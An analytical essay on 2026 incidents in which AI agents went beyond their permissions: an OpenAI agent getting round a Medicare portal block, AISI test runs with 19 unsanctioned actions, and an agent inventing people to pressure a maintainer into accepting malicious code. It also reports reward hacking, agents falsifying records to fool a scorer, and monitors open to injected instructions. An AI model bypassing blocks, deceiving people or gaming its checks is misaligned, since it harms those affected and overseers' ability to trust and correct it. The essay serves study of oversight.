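A single agent caused the Australian incident in June 2026 while looking up public spending on medicine for an internal OpenAI evaluation. When a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, blocked its access to certain information, the agent got round the block. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient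 records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calls the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

The delay is more worrying than the damage. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents tabled in parliament:

| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the incident, after reviewing billions of agent runs |
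| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email |
| Nine days after the email | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, blamed OpenAI for the delay. But government systems had also missed the breach, and he wanted investigators to find out why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that in November the government accepted proposals to create a new regulator and require AI companies to report such incidents immediately. The government plans to introduce the law in 2027, and until then companies decide for themselves whether to disclose an incident.

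### The 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models. It switched off the developers' filters against misuse and deliberately gave its agents access to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. The table shows the number of runs for each model, calculated from the institute's figures.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
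|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. AISI isn't certain when the agents treated their surroundings as real and when they treated them as part of the test.

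Some prompts wrongly suggested that the challenge had no permitted solution. This can't fully explain why agents went out of bounds, because in some runs an agent did so even with the instructions it needed. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet.

### What caused the incidents

Text prediction probably supplied much of the ability, since training data contains plenty of text about software and its flaws. It may also have helped the behaviour spread. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, a record full of mistakes made further mistakes more likely, and a message board full of plans for cheating could have a similar effect. No one has tested this, and models trained to think before answering resisted the effect in those experiments.

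There is better evidence that reward was a cause of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI reviewed the training of its research model and found that attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding systems had become more common during one training run, and that some had earned a reward. In one task, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it found a way to copy the original and scored highly. Reinforcement learning would be expected to produce such a rise, but OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with a model trained without those rewards. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

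The same model can behave very differently depending on how people set it up. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and harness. These are OpenAI's own measurements, but such a large difference suggests that training alone didn't make the attack inevitable.

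Access alone doesn't explain AISI's results either, because models with the same internet access behaved differently. The numbers are small, though, and the runs were not fully independent, since later agents used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left behind. The difference could also come from ability, as a weaker model may not get far enough to do anything serious.

The published accounts of the Medicare breach don't establish what part training played. The agent had internet access and lacked the safeguards of public models, and the portal had a security flaw. Training for reward may have made the agent persist after a refusal, but that is a guess based on the Hugging Face case.

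### The case for an ordinary failure

Many security specialists see the breach as an ordinary security failure. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance, and the record supports this. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led staff to another board, but they advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Instead, the company noticed on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

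Jungco, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, likewise argues that AISI's findings show what happens without continuous technical oversight, not that agents are malicious. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Albert Zomaya, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, objects to the phrase "going rogue" because it suggests that the system developed its own motive. Some commentators suspected a publicity stunt, according to Pinsent Masons. That seems unlikely, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had noticed it.

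The ordinary-failure view is right that better isolation and monitoring would probably have stopped the Hugging Face attack, and that a locked-down internet connection would have stopped most of what AISI saw. It also doesn't require agents to have motives. But it leaves out how the agents differed from ordinary programs. An ordinary program that can't open a file reports an error, whereas the Medicare agent, when it was refused, found another way in that nobody had programmed or requested. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI itself concluded that the attack was a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers and users intend) as much as of security. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, went further and called the attack "a major warning shot".

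### Whether the risk is new

Software has been able to cause harm without anyone reading its output since at least 1988, when the Morris worm, a program that spread by itself, disrupted thousands of computers. The worm's programmer had written every method it used into its code, whereas the agents in 2026 chose their own next steps from the results of earlier ones, so the risk passes the mechanism test.

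It also passes the threshold test for the Hugging Face attack, which required agents to find unknown software flaws and keep working for days, far beyond the time horizons of models from a few years earlier. The case is weaker for the Medicare portal, because it was an old system that much simpler software might have got into.

None of the three incidents clearly passes the dependence test. The 700 attackers were copies of two models, but the harm didn't require many people to rely on those models. Prompt injection could pass the test, because if millions of people give one assistant access to their email, a hidden instruction that works against one user may work against all of them.

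A person can approve every command from one agent, but not from tens of thousands of agents running for days. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of chains of thought when its most capable models use tools in training and evaluations. These monitors are also language models, and the agent's text they take as input could contain instructions for them. During the Hugging Face attack, agents tried to falsify their own records to fool the scorer. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, while OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw altered the logs its monitors read.
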